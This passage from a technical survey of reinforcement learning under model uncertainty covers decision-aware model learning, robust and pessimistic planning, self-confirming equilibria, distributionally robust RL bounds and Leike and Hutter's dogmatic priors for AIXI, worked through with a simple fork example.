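where d gives the discounted frequencies with which π visits each state and action in the real environment, and V is the policy's value function under the model. The log follows different frequencies, so each logged transition needs a weight w(s, a), the ratio of d to the frequency in the log. The agent knows neither the right weights nor the right values. It therefore considers a class W of possible weights and a class 𝒱 of possible value functions, and chooses the model whose worst error over both is smallest:

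$$
\hat{P} = \arg\min_{P}\; \max_{w \in W,\, V \in \mathcal{V}}\; \Bigl|\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\bigl[\,w(s,a)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V(x)] - V(s')\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr| .
$$

For the agent that travels only in dry weather, the correct weights are 1/0.4 = 2.5 for dry trips and 0 for wet ones. With the goal worth 1 and the pit worth 0, the loss is |p − 0.8|, so the agent chooses p = 0.8 and goes right. If W also contains the weights for an agent that travels only in wet weather, the loss becomes the larger of |p − 0.8| and |p − 0.2|. The best model is now p = 0.5, which leaves the agent indifferent between left and right.

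Voloshin and colleagues prove that the chosen model's error in a policy's value is at most γ times the minimised loss. If the agent uses the model to find a policy, that policy falls short of the best one by at most twice that amount. The model class need not contain the true model, but W and 𝒱 must contain suitable weights and value functions, some of which depend on the true dynamics. If any of these are missing, the bound grows according to how poorly the two classes approximate them. The result therefore still assumes realizability, though now mostly of weights and value functions.

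### A lower bound from a false model

The compromise at p = 0.5 shows how one model can serve several purposes badly. Dong, Keramati and Brunskill (2021), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification*, therefore choose the model and the policy together. In a simple version of their example, an east and a west valley each have a path A and a path B. Path A in the east always reaches the goal, and the other three paths reach it half the time. Every model in the class must give path A the same probability of success in both valleys, and likewise for path B.

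An agent that fits a model first may correctly conclude that it should take path A, but its model gives it no reason to prefer the east. If it goes west, it gets half the reward it could have. Dong and colleagues prove that any method that fits the model before choosing the policy can lose this much, even with unlimited data.

The method gives each pair of a policy and a model a pessimistic score, which is the policy's value under the model minus two penalties. The first is for the model's value error, weighted by where the model predicts the policy will go. The second is for time the policy spends where the log has too little data. Going east along path A scores well with a model in which path A always succeeds, because the model is right about that whole route. Going west scores worse with the same model, because in the log path A succeeds only half the time in that direction.

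The agent picks the policy and model pair with the highest score. Each score is an approximate lower bound on the policy's true value, so the highest one is the most informative. A robust planner would instead take the lowest value over its models. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the amount of data and on how well the agent's class of value functions fits. The resulting policy competes with any policy for which the log has enough data and some model is accurate along that policy's route, even if the model is badly wrong elsewhere.

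The experimental evidence is thin. In a one-dimensional control problem with five candidate models, all false, Dong and colleagues' algorithm found the best policy, while minimax model learning chose one whose return was about 5.7 per cent lower. The algorithm scores every pair of model and policy, and it assumes that the sampling distribution of the logged data is known. Dong and colleagues left open how to make it work with neural networks.

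### Recent work on decision-aware models

The best-known system in this tradition is MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games with a model trained to predict values and rewards rather than the next observation. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in this kind of training loss when the model is probabilistic. In practice, the agent compares the value of one sampled prediction with the value of one real outcome. When p is really 0.8, samples from the correct model disagree with the real outcome 32 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts reaching the goal disagrees only 20 per cent of the time, so it has the lower loss. If the safe path gave a reward of 0.9, an agent using that model would go right even though the safe path is better.

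This happens because the loss also penalises variance in the model's predictions. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance from several samples and subtract it, which puts the minimum back at 0.8. The correction clearly helped a MuZero-style agent control simulated humanoids, but made less difference with simulated dogs. Even with the correction, the MuZero loss isn't a reliable way to learn the values of individual states, so they recommend learning those values separately.

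They also proved that a deterministic model can predict expected values exactly in a random environment, if the states and values vary continuously. The model only has to predict a state whose value equals the average. This is impossible at the fork, because neither the goal nor the pit is worth 0.8. In a continuous space, such a model may give the right values without ever predicting what actually happens next.

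### What such a model cannot do

A model that is accurate only where it affects current decisions may fail when those decisions change. Suppose the middle of the three next states becomes worth 1 and the other two become worthless. The true expected value is now 0.3, but the model that had zero loss predicts 0 because it gives that state no probability. Similarly, when the rain comes, the agent that chose p = 0.8 for dry weather keeps going right and loses 0.3 per trip, whereas it would have gone left if it had used the maximum-likelihood model.

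Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, showed that a model's usefulness depends on which variables it gets wrong and on the task. In their small grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and half of the 12 state variables have no effect on the task. The agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time with a model that was wrong about irrelevant variables, but 37 per cent with one that was wrong about relevant variables, although the models' total prediction errors differed by only 1 per cent. They then changed the task so that a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two goals was safe. Success with a model that had errors in the colour fell from 97 to 82 per cent, while success with a slightly less accurate model that had errors in another variable stayed at 97 per cent.

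Knowing which variables matter did not make it easy to train a better model. When Wang and colleagues gave the relevant variables more weight in training, success fell from 75 to 35 per cent. Dropping the irrelevant variables reduced it to 4 per cent. Giving more weight to rare but critical events, such as picking up the key, raised success only from 75 to 79 per cent, a change within the margin of error.

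A change of policy can cause the same trouble as a change of reward. In 2024, Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's learned model was accurate on the trajectories it had trained on but generalised poorly to policies it had not seen. This limits an agent's ability to use such a model to find a policy very different from its current one.

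## Does worst-case planning keep an agent from learning?

A pessimistic agent may avoid the one action that would correct its beliefs. Or it may explore, but in a training environment where the worst-case situations it plans for never occur. A better exploration rule helps only with the first problem.

### An agent that will not look

At the fork, the agent whose uncertainty set runs from 0.3 to 0.9 goes left, because going right might be worth only 0.3. Going left never narrows the set, so the agent goes left on every trip. Since p is actually 0.8, it loses 0.3 per trip compared with going right. A certainty-equivalent agent with an estimate of 0.6 would have gone right and started to learn p.

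Looking further ahead doesn't help. Suppose the agent has 1,000 trips left and compares complete plans, including ones that go right a few times and then adapt to the results. If p is 0.3, each trip to the right earns 0.2 less on average than a trip to the left, whatever the agent learns from it. Any plan that might go right therefore has a worst-case total below the 500 the agent gets by always going left. Unlike a far-sighted Bayesian agent, a worst-case planner with this set gives no weight to what it might learn, because going left is already the best option in its worst case.

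The result changes if the agent minimises its worst-case regret instead of maximising its worst-case value. Always going left has a regret of 400 if p is 0.9. If the agent instead goes right 20 times, and continues only if more than ten of those trips reach the goal, its expected regret is at most about 25 for any p in the set. So an agent can plan for the worst case and still explore, if it counts missed opportunities when it evaluates the worst case.

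An agent that maximises worst-case value doesn't always stop learning. If the interval ran from 0.55 to 0.9, or if the left-hand path gave a reward of only 0.2, the agent would go right every time and narrow its interval. It stops learning when a familiar option is better than the worst case of an unfamiliar one. URBE and RH-UCRL avoid this by building exploration into a robust planner.

### Why more caution can mean more traps

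In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) prove a general result about this kind of trap. They study people who play the same game many times against opponents from a large population. After each round, players get some feedback, such as their own payoff. Over time, players learn how often each kind of feedback follows the strategy they use, but can remain wrong about the strategies they don't use.

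Let σ\* be the true distribution of the opponents' behaviour, and let Σ(s, σ\*) be the set of distributions that would give a player using strategy s the same long-run feedback as σ\*. In the fork, we can treat nature as the opponent and p as its behaviour. Σ then contains every value of p that the agent considered at the start if it goes left, but only 0.8 if it goes right.

A player with a belief μ over distributions values a strategy at

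$$
V_\phi(s,\mu) \;=\; \phi^{-1}\!\left(\int \phi\bigl(U(s,\sigma)\bigr)\, d\mu(\sigma)\right),
$$

where U is the expected payoff and φ is an increasing function that captures the player's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, V is the ordinary Bayesian average. If φ is concave, unfavourable distributions count for more. As the curvature grows without limit, V approaches the worst case among the distributions that μ considers possible. The formula therefore covers Bayesian agents, robust planners and everything in between.

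Suppose an agent at the fork thinks p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, and let φ(x) = −exp(−θx), where a larger θ means more aversion. Going right is worth 0.6 to a Bayesian agent. With this φ, it is worth about 0.51 when θ is 2 and about 0.45 when θ is 4, and its value approaches 0.3 as θ goes to infinity. The agent goes left once θ exceeds about 2.4, even though its belief is the same.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, every strategy in use is the best one under some belief that gives weight only to distributions in Σ(s, σ\*). Nobody then sees anything that contradicts the belief behind their choice. Battigalli and colleagues' main theorem is that every self-confirming equilibrium for one group of players is also one for a more ambiguity-averse group. Let s\* be the strategy in use, s any alternative, ψ the less averse attitude and φ the more averse one. Then

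$$
V_\phi(s^{*},\mu) = U(s^{*},\sigma^{*}) = V_\psi(s^{*},\mu) \;\ge\; V_\psi(s,\mu) \;\ge\; V_\phi(s,\mu).
$$

The two equalities hold because the player has learned the expected payoff of s\* from long experience, so no ambiguity remains to lower its value. The first inequality holds because s\* was already the best choice for the less averse player. The second holds because greater aversion can only lower the value of an alternative under the same belief, so a more cautious player has even less reason to switch.

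Agents that aren't cautious can also get stuck, which is consistent with the theorem. A short-sighted Bayesian agent that expects p to be 0.45 goes left forever too, so going left at the fork is self-confirming at every level of aversion. But Battigalli and colleagues give an example in which caution creates new traps. A player can take a safe payoff of slightly more than 1 or enter one of two games of guessing heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one. The high-stakes game pays 4 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

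A Bayesian player always thinks that at least one of the two guesses, heads or tails, has a probability of half or more, so they value the high-stakes game at 2 or more and never take the safe payoff. They also can't settle on the low-stakes game, because they would learn that they earn only 1.5 on average. A player who is moderately averse to unknown risks can settle there, because they know the risks of that game but not those of the high-stakes game. A player who plans for the worst case can settle on the safe payoff, because any particular guess might always be wrong.

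These traps arise only if players cannot randomise. A player who tossed a coin to choose between heads and tails would guarantee an average of 2 in the high-stakes game. Randomising would not help at the fork, where any mixture of left and right has a worst-case value below 0.5.

The theorem requires players to observe their own payoffs. Without that, more caution can remove an equilibrium. Suppose the agent at the fork never found out whether its trips to the right had reached the goal. A Bayesian agent that expected p to be 0.6 could go right forever, but a worst-case agent with the interval from 0.3 to 0.9 could not, because experience would never rule out 0.3.

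The theorem also assumes a stationary environment and players who care only about their current payoff. It describes where learning can stop, but not how often a player will end up there. A patient Bayesian agent might escape a trap by experimenting before its beliefs settle.

Battigalli and colleagues show that if feedback doesn't depend on the player's own strategy, every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone responds optimally to how the others really behave. An agent that could see from the left-hand path how the right-hand one turned out would eventually learn p and go right, however cautious it was. This condition on feedback resembles Mandl's condition in adaptive control.

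### When the agent distrusts all its models

The players in that theory may not know which distribution is correct, but they trust that the correct one is among those they consider. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis, studies players who fear that all their models are wrong. (In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, players may also have only false models, but they don't guard against that possibility.) For each reference model q, the player scores an action a by

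$$
\min_{p}\;\bigl\{\,U(a,p) + c(p,q)\,\bigr\},
$$

where p ranges over all possible models, including those outside the player's own set, and c is a cost that grows as p moves away from q. A lower cost means a more fearful player, since distant models then weigh more heavily. The player combines the scores across its reference models to choose an action.

For such players, more caution can remove an equilibrium. Formenti's counterexample has the same payoffs as the fork, with 0.5 for the safe action and 1 or 0 for the risky one. Suppose the right-hand path always reaches the goal, and the agent knows this from complete feedback. Let the penalty be λ(p − q)², with q equal to 1, so that a smaller λ means more caution. If λ is 1, the worst case is p = 0.5, and going right scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the agent goes right. If λ is below 0.5, the worst case is p = 0 and going right scores only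 λ, so the agent goes left, and going right is no longer an equilibrium.

Battigalli and colleagues' argument fails at its first step, because experience no longer determines the value the agent assigns to the action it is using. However often the right-hand path has succeeded, the agent still lowers that path's score to allow for a model that contradicts the record. At the ordinary fork, where only going right gives information about p, such an agent could learn p accurately, leave the path anyway, and stop collecting data on it.

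The example is unusually stark because its cost is quadratic. If the cost is instead λ times the relative entropy, a path that always succeeds keeps its full value of 1, and Formenti shows that equilibria in which nobody randomises survive under costs of this kind. But the problem returns when the path can fail. If it reaches the goal 80 per cent of the time, going right scores about 0.70 with λ at 1 and about 0.38 with λ at 0.25, so the more fearful agent still leaves.

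Formenti restores the original theorem with two conditions. Players must observe their payoffs, and the penalty must be infinite for any alternative model whose predicted feedback for the action under consideration differs from q's. Any remaining alternative then gives the action the same expected payoff as q does, so the minimum reduces to U(a, q). The player's only remaining ambiguity is about which reference model is right.

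This is a strong assumption. Formenti acknowledges that players with such costs behave as if they no longer feared misspecification. A separate result, which needs neither condition, shows that when feedback becomes less informative, every existing equilibrium remains and new ones may appear, whatever the players' attitudes. Formenti doesn't model the learning process that would lead players to any of these equilibria.

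### An agent that cannot look

Exploration can help the agent at the fork because it can always take the right-hand path. But Lu and colleagues construct a problem in which no action leads to the missing information. The problem has two states, good and bad. The agent earns 1 for each step in the good state and nothing in the bad one. Each episode starts in the good state and lasts three steps.

During training, the agent stays in the good state whatever it does. From the bad state, one action would return it to the good state with probability, say, 0.9 and the other with probability 0.4, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Its goal is to learn a policy that performs well in the worst case over a total-variation ball of radius ρ around the training dynamics, with ρ = 0.1, say.

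The worst model in the ball moves the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1 at each step, so the agent needs to know which action is better in the bad state. Its worst-case total is 2.79 if its policy uses the better action there and 2.74 otherwise. In training, every policy earns exactly 3, and the agent can't tell from anything it sees which action is better.

No algorithm can avoid this. Consider two worlds that differ only in which action is better in the bad state. They produce identical training data, so an algorithm must choose each action with the same probability in both. Because the right choice in one world is wrong in the other, the algorithm's robust regret in the two worlds adds up to 0.05 per episode. It therefore averages at least 0.025 in at least one of them, however long training lasts.

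Over K episodes, this gives a lower bound on robust regret proportional to ρK. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes, whose length is proportional to H, and obtain a bound of order ρHK. When regret grows in proportion to K, the average shortfall per episode never goes to zero.

The same problem is easy if the agent has a simulator that it can query in any state. The agent starts in the bad state and tries one of the actions 20 times. If at least 14 attempts succeed, it concludes that this is the better action, and it will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The difficulty therefore comes from how the agent collects its data, since a robust planner with the right data would have no trouble. RH-UCRL could also avoid the problem, because it assumes that an adversary can disturb the system during training, and the adversary might push the agent into the bad state.

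Lu and colleagues note that the problem remains hard even if the training environment can enter the bad state, with probability 2^−H at each step. When H, the number of steps per episode, is 30, that is about one chance in a billion per step. An ordinary agent could safely ignore such a rare state, but a robust agent can't if it would often enter that state under the worst-case model.

### When the worst state has nothing to teach

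Lu and colleagues identify a class of problems in which this difficulty disappears. Their vanishing-minimal-value assumption is that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero, so in at least one state even the best policy earns nothing in the worst case. A simple example is a breakdown state, where the agent earns no further reward and cannot recover during the episode.

The assumption helps because of how a total-variation adversary behaves. For next-state values V and training probabilities P, the worst-case average over a ball of radius ρ is

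$$
\sup_{\eta}\;\Bigl\{\eta - \mathbb{E}_{P}\bigl[(\eta - V)_{+}\bigr] - \rho\,\bigl(\eta - \min_{s} V(s)\bigr)_{+}\Bigr\},
$$

where η is a number between 0 and the length of the episode, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The agent can estimate the average under P from training data. The minimum of V may belong to a state that it never visits, but the assumption tells it that this minimum is zero.

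In the two-state example, the bad state is worth more than zero because the agent can escape from it, and its value depends on the action the agent takes there. If we add a state of permanent breakdown, the adversary sends the agent to that state instead, where every action earns nothing and the agent has nothing to learn.

However, a designer can add a breakdown to the model only if the task really has one. Adding one for convenience would introduce harsher changes into the uncertainty set and lower the best worst-case total in the example from 2.79 to 2.71. Lu and colleagues apply the fail-state assumption to inventory control, where the fail-state is an emergency that occurs when unmet orders pass a threshold.

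They show that, under the assumption, the worst case over the ball equals 1 − ρ times the worst case over a different set, in which no next state can be more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as in training. For example, if ρ is 0.1 and three next states worth 1, 0.5 and 0 have training probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, those probabilities can rise to at most 0.667, 0.333 and 0.111. The lowest average value within those limits is about 0.722. Multiplying it by 0.9 gives 0.65, the worst case over the ball. Training data are enough because every distribution in the new set gives probability only to next states that can occur in training.

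Lu and colleagues' algorithm, OPROVI-TV, repeats three steps in each episode:

1. It estimates the training dynamics from the transitions recorded so far.
2. It works backwards from the end of the episode to compute an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each action's worst-case value. The gap between them depends on a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often.
3. It follows the policy with the highest optimistic estimates, and records what happens.

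Like RH-UCRL, the algorithm is optimistic only about what it hasn't yet measured. The fork satisfies the assumption because the pit is worth nothing. If p is 0.8 in training and may later differ by up to 0.4, the agent tries the right-hand path, learns that it guarantees only 0.4, and settles on the left. It then earns 0.3 less per trip in training than it would on the right, but it has no robust regret and it learned p before deciding.

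With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best worst-case value after a number of episodes of order

$$
\min\{H,\,1/\rho\}\;\frac{H^{2} S A}{\varepsilon^{2}},
$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With ρ at zero, this matches the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. With 100 steps per episode and ρ at 0.1, the bound is ten times smaller. A larger uncertainty set therefore makes learning easier here. In the worst case, the agent has a 10 per cent chance at every step of losing all further reward, so rewards more than a few dozen steps away hardly affect its choices. But the policy it learns more quickly is also one that largely ignores the distant future.

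### Other uncertainty sets

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, replace the assumption about the worst state with one about how often the agent visits each state. For every policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state under the worst-case model by the probability in training. The largest of these ratios, C, is called the supremal visitation ratio. At the fork, p is 0.8 in training and can change by 0.2, so the agent falls into the pit on 20 per cent of trips to the right in training and 40 per cent in the worst case. C is therefore 2 at the fork, but it is infinite in the two-state example.

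Their algorithm, ORBIT, also adds a bonus to estimates of worst-case value. It handles balls based on total variation, relative entropy or the χ² divergence, which sums the squared differences between two sets of probabilities, each divided by the training probability. It also handles a softer version of the problem, in which a penalty for changing the dynamics replaces the fixed limit on the adversary.

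For all three kinds of ball, the regret bound grows as √(CK), and He and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on C and K. A problem where the ratio C is 1,000 can therefore need about 1,000 times as many episodes as a similar problem where C is 1. The same researchers construct problems with A actions where C is 2^(2A), or about a million for ten actions, and every algorithm has regret of order 2^A√K.

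The ratio also helps explain why fail-states make learning possible with total-variation sets. He et al. show that when there are fail-states, the worst-case model never makes a transition to any non-fail state more likely than it was in training. States that are rare in training stay rare in the worst case, so mistakes there do little harm.

Their experiments are small but agree with the theory. In a six-state problem, the gap between the learned policy and the best one grew as C increased. In a five-state problem, the non-robust agent's reward fell rapidly as the test environment diverged from the training environment, and every robust version outperformed it once the perturbation exceeded 0.6.

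Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, aim to drop both assumptions. They study χ² and relative-entropy balls, and argue that rarely visited states cause problems only with total-variation sets. Their algorithm, RVI-f, again combines a robust plan with an exploration bonus. The table compares the three sets of results, with Ghosh and colleagues' figures converted from single steps to episodes.

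| Work | Uncertainty set | Main condition | Episodes needed, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Total variation | The worst state is worth zero | min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SA/ε² |
| He and colleagues | Total variation | Finite, moderate C | C · H⁴S³A/ε² |
| He and colleagues | χ² | Finite, moderate C | (1 + √ρ)² · C · H⁴S³A/ε² |
| He and colleagues | Relative entropy | Moderate C, and no non-zero transition probability below m | (1 + H√S/(ρm))² · C · H²SA/ε² |
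| Ghosh and colleagues | χ² | None stated | (1 + ρ) · H⁴SA/ε² |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Relative entropy | A lower limit on a variable in the worst-case calculation | exp(2H²) · H⁴SA/(mε²) |

In the last row, m is the smallest non-zero transition probability under the best robust policy. The exponential factor in that row is about 7 × 10⁸⁶ for ten-step episodes, so the bound is uninformative except for very short episodes. The lower bound that Ghosh and colleagues prove for relative-entropy sets does not have this factor, so a much better algorithm or proof may be possible.

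Ghosh and colleagues' bound for χ² sets would be a large improvement, but the claim behind it conflicts with He and colleagues' hard examples. Ghosh and colleagues are right that a worst-case model from a χ² or relative-entropy set can't put probability on a state that never occurs in training. Under such a model, the agent in Lu and colleagues' two-state example would never leave the good state. Over many steps, though, a worst-case model from these sets can make a very rare state common.

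In a hypothetical corridor with 20 stages, an agent in training has an even chance at each stage of getting out, which earns 1, or of being carried further in. The far end has two doors, one leading to a reward of 0.5 and the other to nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In training, it reaches the doors about once in a million episodes. But a χ² ball of radius 1 lets the adversary make it certain that the agent is carried further in at every stage, so in the worst case the agent always reaches the doors. Until it has reached them in training, it can only guess which door to choose, and its average robust regret is 0.25 per episode.

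A relative-entropy ball of radius 0.7 allows the same change. Smaller balls cause the same problem in longer corridors if the chance of being carried further in is higher. The number of training episodes needed to see the doors grows exponentially with corridor length, while the χ² bound in the table grows only polynomially. That bound therefore can't hold at a fixed accuracy for long corridors, unless some further condition excludes such corridors.

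J. Dong, J. Li and colleagues claimed regret of order √K for total-variation sets in environments where any state can follow any other, but both Lu and colleagues and He and colleagues report serious errors in that work. Optimistic exploration seems sound for robust learning, but so far the convincing guarantees require some assumption that links the states reached in the worst case to the states the agent can visit.

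### When refusing to look is right

A defender of pessimism can reply that an agent should sometimes avoid testing its worst-case assumptions. Suppose again that a fall into the pit ends all future reward and that the agent has 1,000 trips left. Even an agent that knew p to be 0.9 would go left until only six trips remained, because before then a one-in-ten chance of losing all later reward outweighs the extra reward from one trip to the right. If p were lower, the agent would wait even longer before going right. An agent with the interval from 0.3 to 0.9 therefore loses nothing by not knowing p until the last few trips.

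The reply is much weaker when the agent can recover. If the agent returns to the fork after a fall, 20 trial trips reduce expected reward by at most 4 units for any p in the interval, and the information from them could add nearly 400 over the remaining trips.

Lu and colleagues' fail-states lie between these cases. The agent can't leave them during an episode, but it then starts a new episode, so it can fail thousands of times while it learns. If it trains in a simulator, those failures do no harm, and it can explore freely before acting cautiously in the real world. This works only to the extent that the simulator includes the situations that matter. Without a safe place to practise, the agent has to rely on records of other agents' experience, or on a mentor such as the one Cohen and Hutter propose.

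The pessimist's reply also depends on the agent being right about which failures are permanent. An agent that wrongly believes it could never climb out of the pit will go left almost every time, just like an agent that really couldn't. After 900 trips, both have the same record of 900 safe rewards, so the record can't show which agent was right about the pit.

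## Does experience correct a misleading prior?

The Beta(1, 9) prior, which includes eight imaginary falls into the pit, does not rule out the true value, p = 0.8. After a typical run of 14 trips to the right, the agent's mean for p would exceed one half, and it would go right from then on. But the prior makes each of those trips look like a bad choice to the agent.

### The same prior under different rules

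A posterior sampler goes right whenever the value it draws for p exceeds 0.5. Under Beta(1, 9), that happens on one trip in 512. If the first trip to the right reaches the goal, the posterior becomes Beta(2, 9) and the probability of going right rises to 11/1,024, or about one in 93. If the trip ends in the pit, the probability falls to one in 1,024. The sampler eventually recovers, but on average it first makes about 1,200 trips to the left and loses about 360 units of reward. With a flat prior, it would make about five such trips and lose less than 2 units. Under Beta(1, 9), a sampler with only 500 trips has a 38 per cent chance of never going right.

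An optimist may do worse than the sampler. The lowest 95 per cent of the prior's probability mass covers values of p from 0 to about 0.28. A pessimist who trusts this range values the right-hand path at 0, and an optimist values it at about 0.28, so both go left forever.

The optimistic agent eventually goes right if its confidence level rises with time. Cai and colleagues describe one such rule, BayesUCB. On trip t of T, the agent acts as if p equals an upper limit, chosen so that p has probability 1/(t log T) of exceeding it. With T = 1,000, this limit passes one half on trip 75, and the agent goes right. If it falls into the pit, it tries again on trip 149.

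Experience is less likely to correct the prior of a Bayes-optimal agent, which accounts for everything it might learn when it plans. Under its prior, the first trip to the right lowers expected reward by 0.4. Knowing p exactly would add only 1/10,240 per trip, because the prior gives so little probability to values above one half. A plan that includes a trip to the right therefore can't beat always going left unless more than about 4,000 trips remain. With 1,000 trips ahead, the agent always goes left and loses 300 units, even though its choice is optimal under its prior.

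This reluctance would be sensible if p really did follow Beta(1, 9) across many forks, since the right-hand path would be better at only one fork in 512. Cai and colleagues point out that screening out actions unlikely to be best makes an informative prior valuable when there are many actions. With a correct prior, a posterior sampler plays an action less than once on average in T rounds if that action's prior probability of being best is below 1/T. When the prior is wrong, the same screening can keep the sampler from trying the best action.

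### A fear that no observation weakens

A sufficiently patient Bayes-optimal agent would eventually correct its mistake at the fork, because even a small chance of a better path is worth testing when enough trips remain. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a prior for which even patience does not help. The paper is about AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal over all computable environments, including ones where the next observation depends on the whole history. It gives each of them a positive prior probability, so the true environment is among its candidates if that environment is computable. AIXI is itself incomputable, so nobody can run it, but researchers have used it as a standard for what an ideal learner would do.

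AIXI's prior usually favours environments with short programs. A program's length depends on the programming language, which the theory represents as a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such bound holds for an agent that acts.

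Their construction works with any computable policy π, however foolish:

1. It starts from any universal mixture ξ, a weighted average of all computable environments in which every weight is positive.
2. It defines a new environment ν that produces the same observations and rewards as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. From the first departure onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this state hell.
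3. It mixes the two, with most of the weight on ν:

$$
\xi' \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu \;+\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .
$$

The new mixture still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is as universal as the old one. Now suppose that the agent has followed π and observed some history h. Since ν and ξ gave h the same probability, the posterior probability of ν is

$$
\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},
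$$

which is also its share of the weight before the agent observed anything. No history that the agent can produce by following π, however long, moves this number.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values, which are weighted averages of future rewards, do too. An agent that departs from π gets nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent expects more than ε from following π, it follows π. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ the dogmatic prior.

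If π is the policy of always going left at the fork and ε is 0.1, the agent assigns a probability of about 91 per cent to the hypothesis that going right leads to hell. Its expected reward is 0.5 for going left and at most 0.09 for going right. A longer future does not make trying the right-hand path more attractive, because the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain. The agent would go right only if its expected reward for going left fell below about 0.09.

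Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem relies on the same device, a model that matches the true one except that it gives no reward after some unprecedented event. This model leads the agent to avoid the event, which protects it if the event would be catastrophic but keeps it in a bad habit if the event is harmless. The agent cannot tell from its data which is the case.

Leike and Hutter derive a stronger result from the theorem. For any computable policy π and any margin, some universal prior makes AIXI's value differ from π's by less than that margin in every environment. The proof uses discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the first 459 steps carry more than 99 per cent of the total weight. Only finitely many histories of that length are possible, so π has a lowest value along them, and setting ε below that value makes the agent follow π for all 459 steps. The result also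 undermines a measure of intelligence proposed by Hutter and Shane Legg, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments. If that average uses a different universal prior from AIXI's, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy can score close to the maximum.

None of this contradicts the theorems showing that Bayesian agents learn. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own actions correctly, but generally not those of the actions it avoids. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, find a similar gap for agents that predict their own behaviour as well as the world's. When the truth is among such an agent's hypotheses, its predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth. Among other such agents, however, its behaviour is guaranteed only to become nearly optimal according to its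 own beliefs, which may still be wrong about actions it never tries.

The theorem proves that bad universal priors exist but not how common they are, and it is fair to object that nobody would choose one with 91 per cent of its weight on hell. Still, it shows that a prior can include the true environment and be inadequate, and Leike and Hutter see no accepted criterion for a "natural" machine that would exclude the bad priors. The remedies they mention, which include an added exploration component, agents that seek knowledge for its own sake, and optimism, all change how the agent acts and leave the prior unchanged.

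### What posterior sampling restores

Posterior sampling is another such remedy. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that it is asymptotically optimal in general environments, which need not be Markov or fully observable. The value of the agent's policy therefore converges to that of the best policy. The theorem assumes that the true environment belongs to a known, countable class, but it does not require a well-chosen prior. It therefore covers cases in which a Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior never recovers.

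The fork example shows why. The sampler with the dogmatic prior draws hell on about ten trips in eleven and goes left. On the other trips, it draws a different environment and goes right if that is best there. If it reaches the goal, the reward of 1 immediately rules out hell. If it falls into the pit, its next trip left rules out hell, because the reward is 0.5 and in hell it would be 0. Going right therefore eliminates, within one or two trips, a belief that only going left would never have weakened.

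If the hell is real, though, the sampler enters it just as readily, after about 11 trips on average, and loses all the reward it could have earned later. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the criterion compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position, and in hell every policy earns zero. To bound regret, Leike must also assume that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes. Posterior sampling then has sublinear regret, so its average loss per step goes to zero.

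So a posterior sampler corrects a misleading prior if the true environment is in the model class and mistakes are reversible. When either condition fails, the theorem gives no useful protection. Even when both hold, it guarantees correction only in the limit, which can be slow to arrive. The sampler at the fork needed 1,200 wasted trips to overcome a prior much milder than the dogmatic one.

### A prior that outlasts the agent

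Even when posterior sampling would eventually overcome a wrong prior, the agent may run out of rounds first. Cai and colleagues give an example in which this happens no matter how many rounds the agent has.

Each action in their example is either safe or risky, and the agent can see which. The agent knows that a safe action yields a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. A risky action yields a reward of 1 with probability either 3/4 or 1/4. These two values are equally common among risky actions, but the agent's prior gives 3/4 a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of rounds it will play.

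Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one for 1,000 rounds. The risky action has a 1/2 chance of being better, but the agent's prior gives it only a one-in-a-million chance. A posterior sampler tries the risky action only when it samples a model in which that action is better, so the probability that it ever does so in 1,000 rounds is at most one in a thousand. If the risky action is in fact better, the agent almost always loses 1/4 in every round, so the average loss over both cases is about 1/8 per round. With a million rounds the average loss is still about 1/8, because the prior is made more extreme as the number of rounds grows.

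The example works only because the prior gets worse as T grows. An agent whose prior stayed at one in a million would try the risky action after about a million rounds, and its average loss would eventually shrink toward zero, as Leike's theorem implies.

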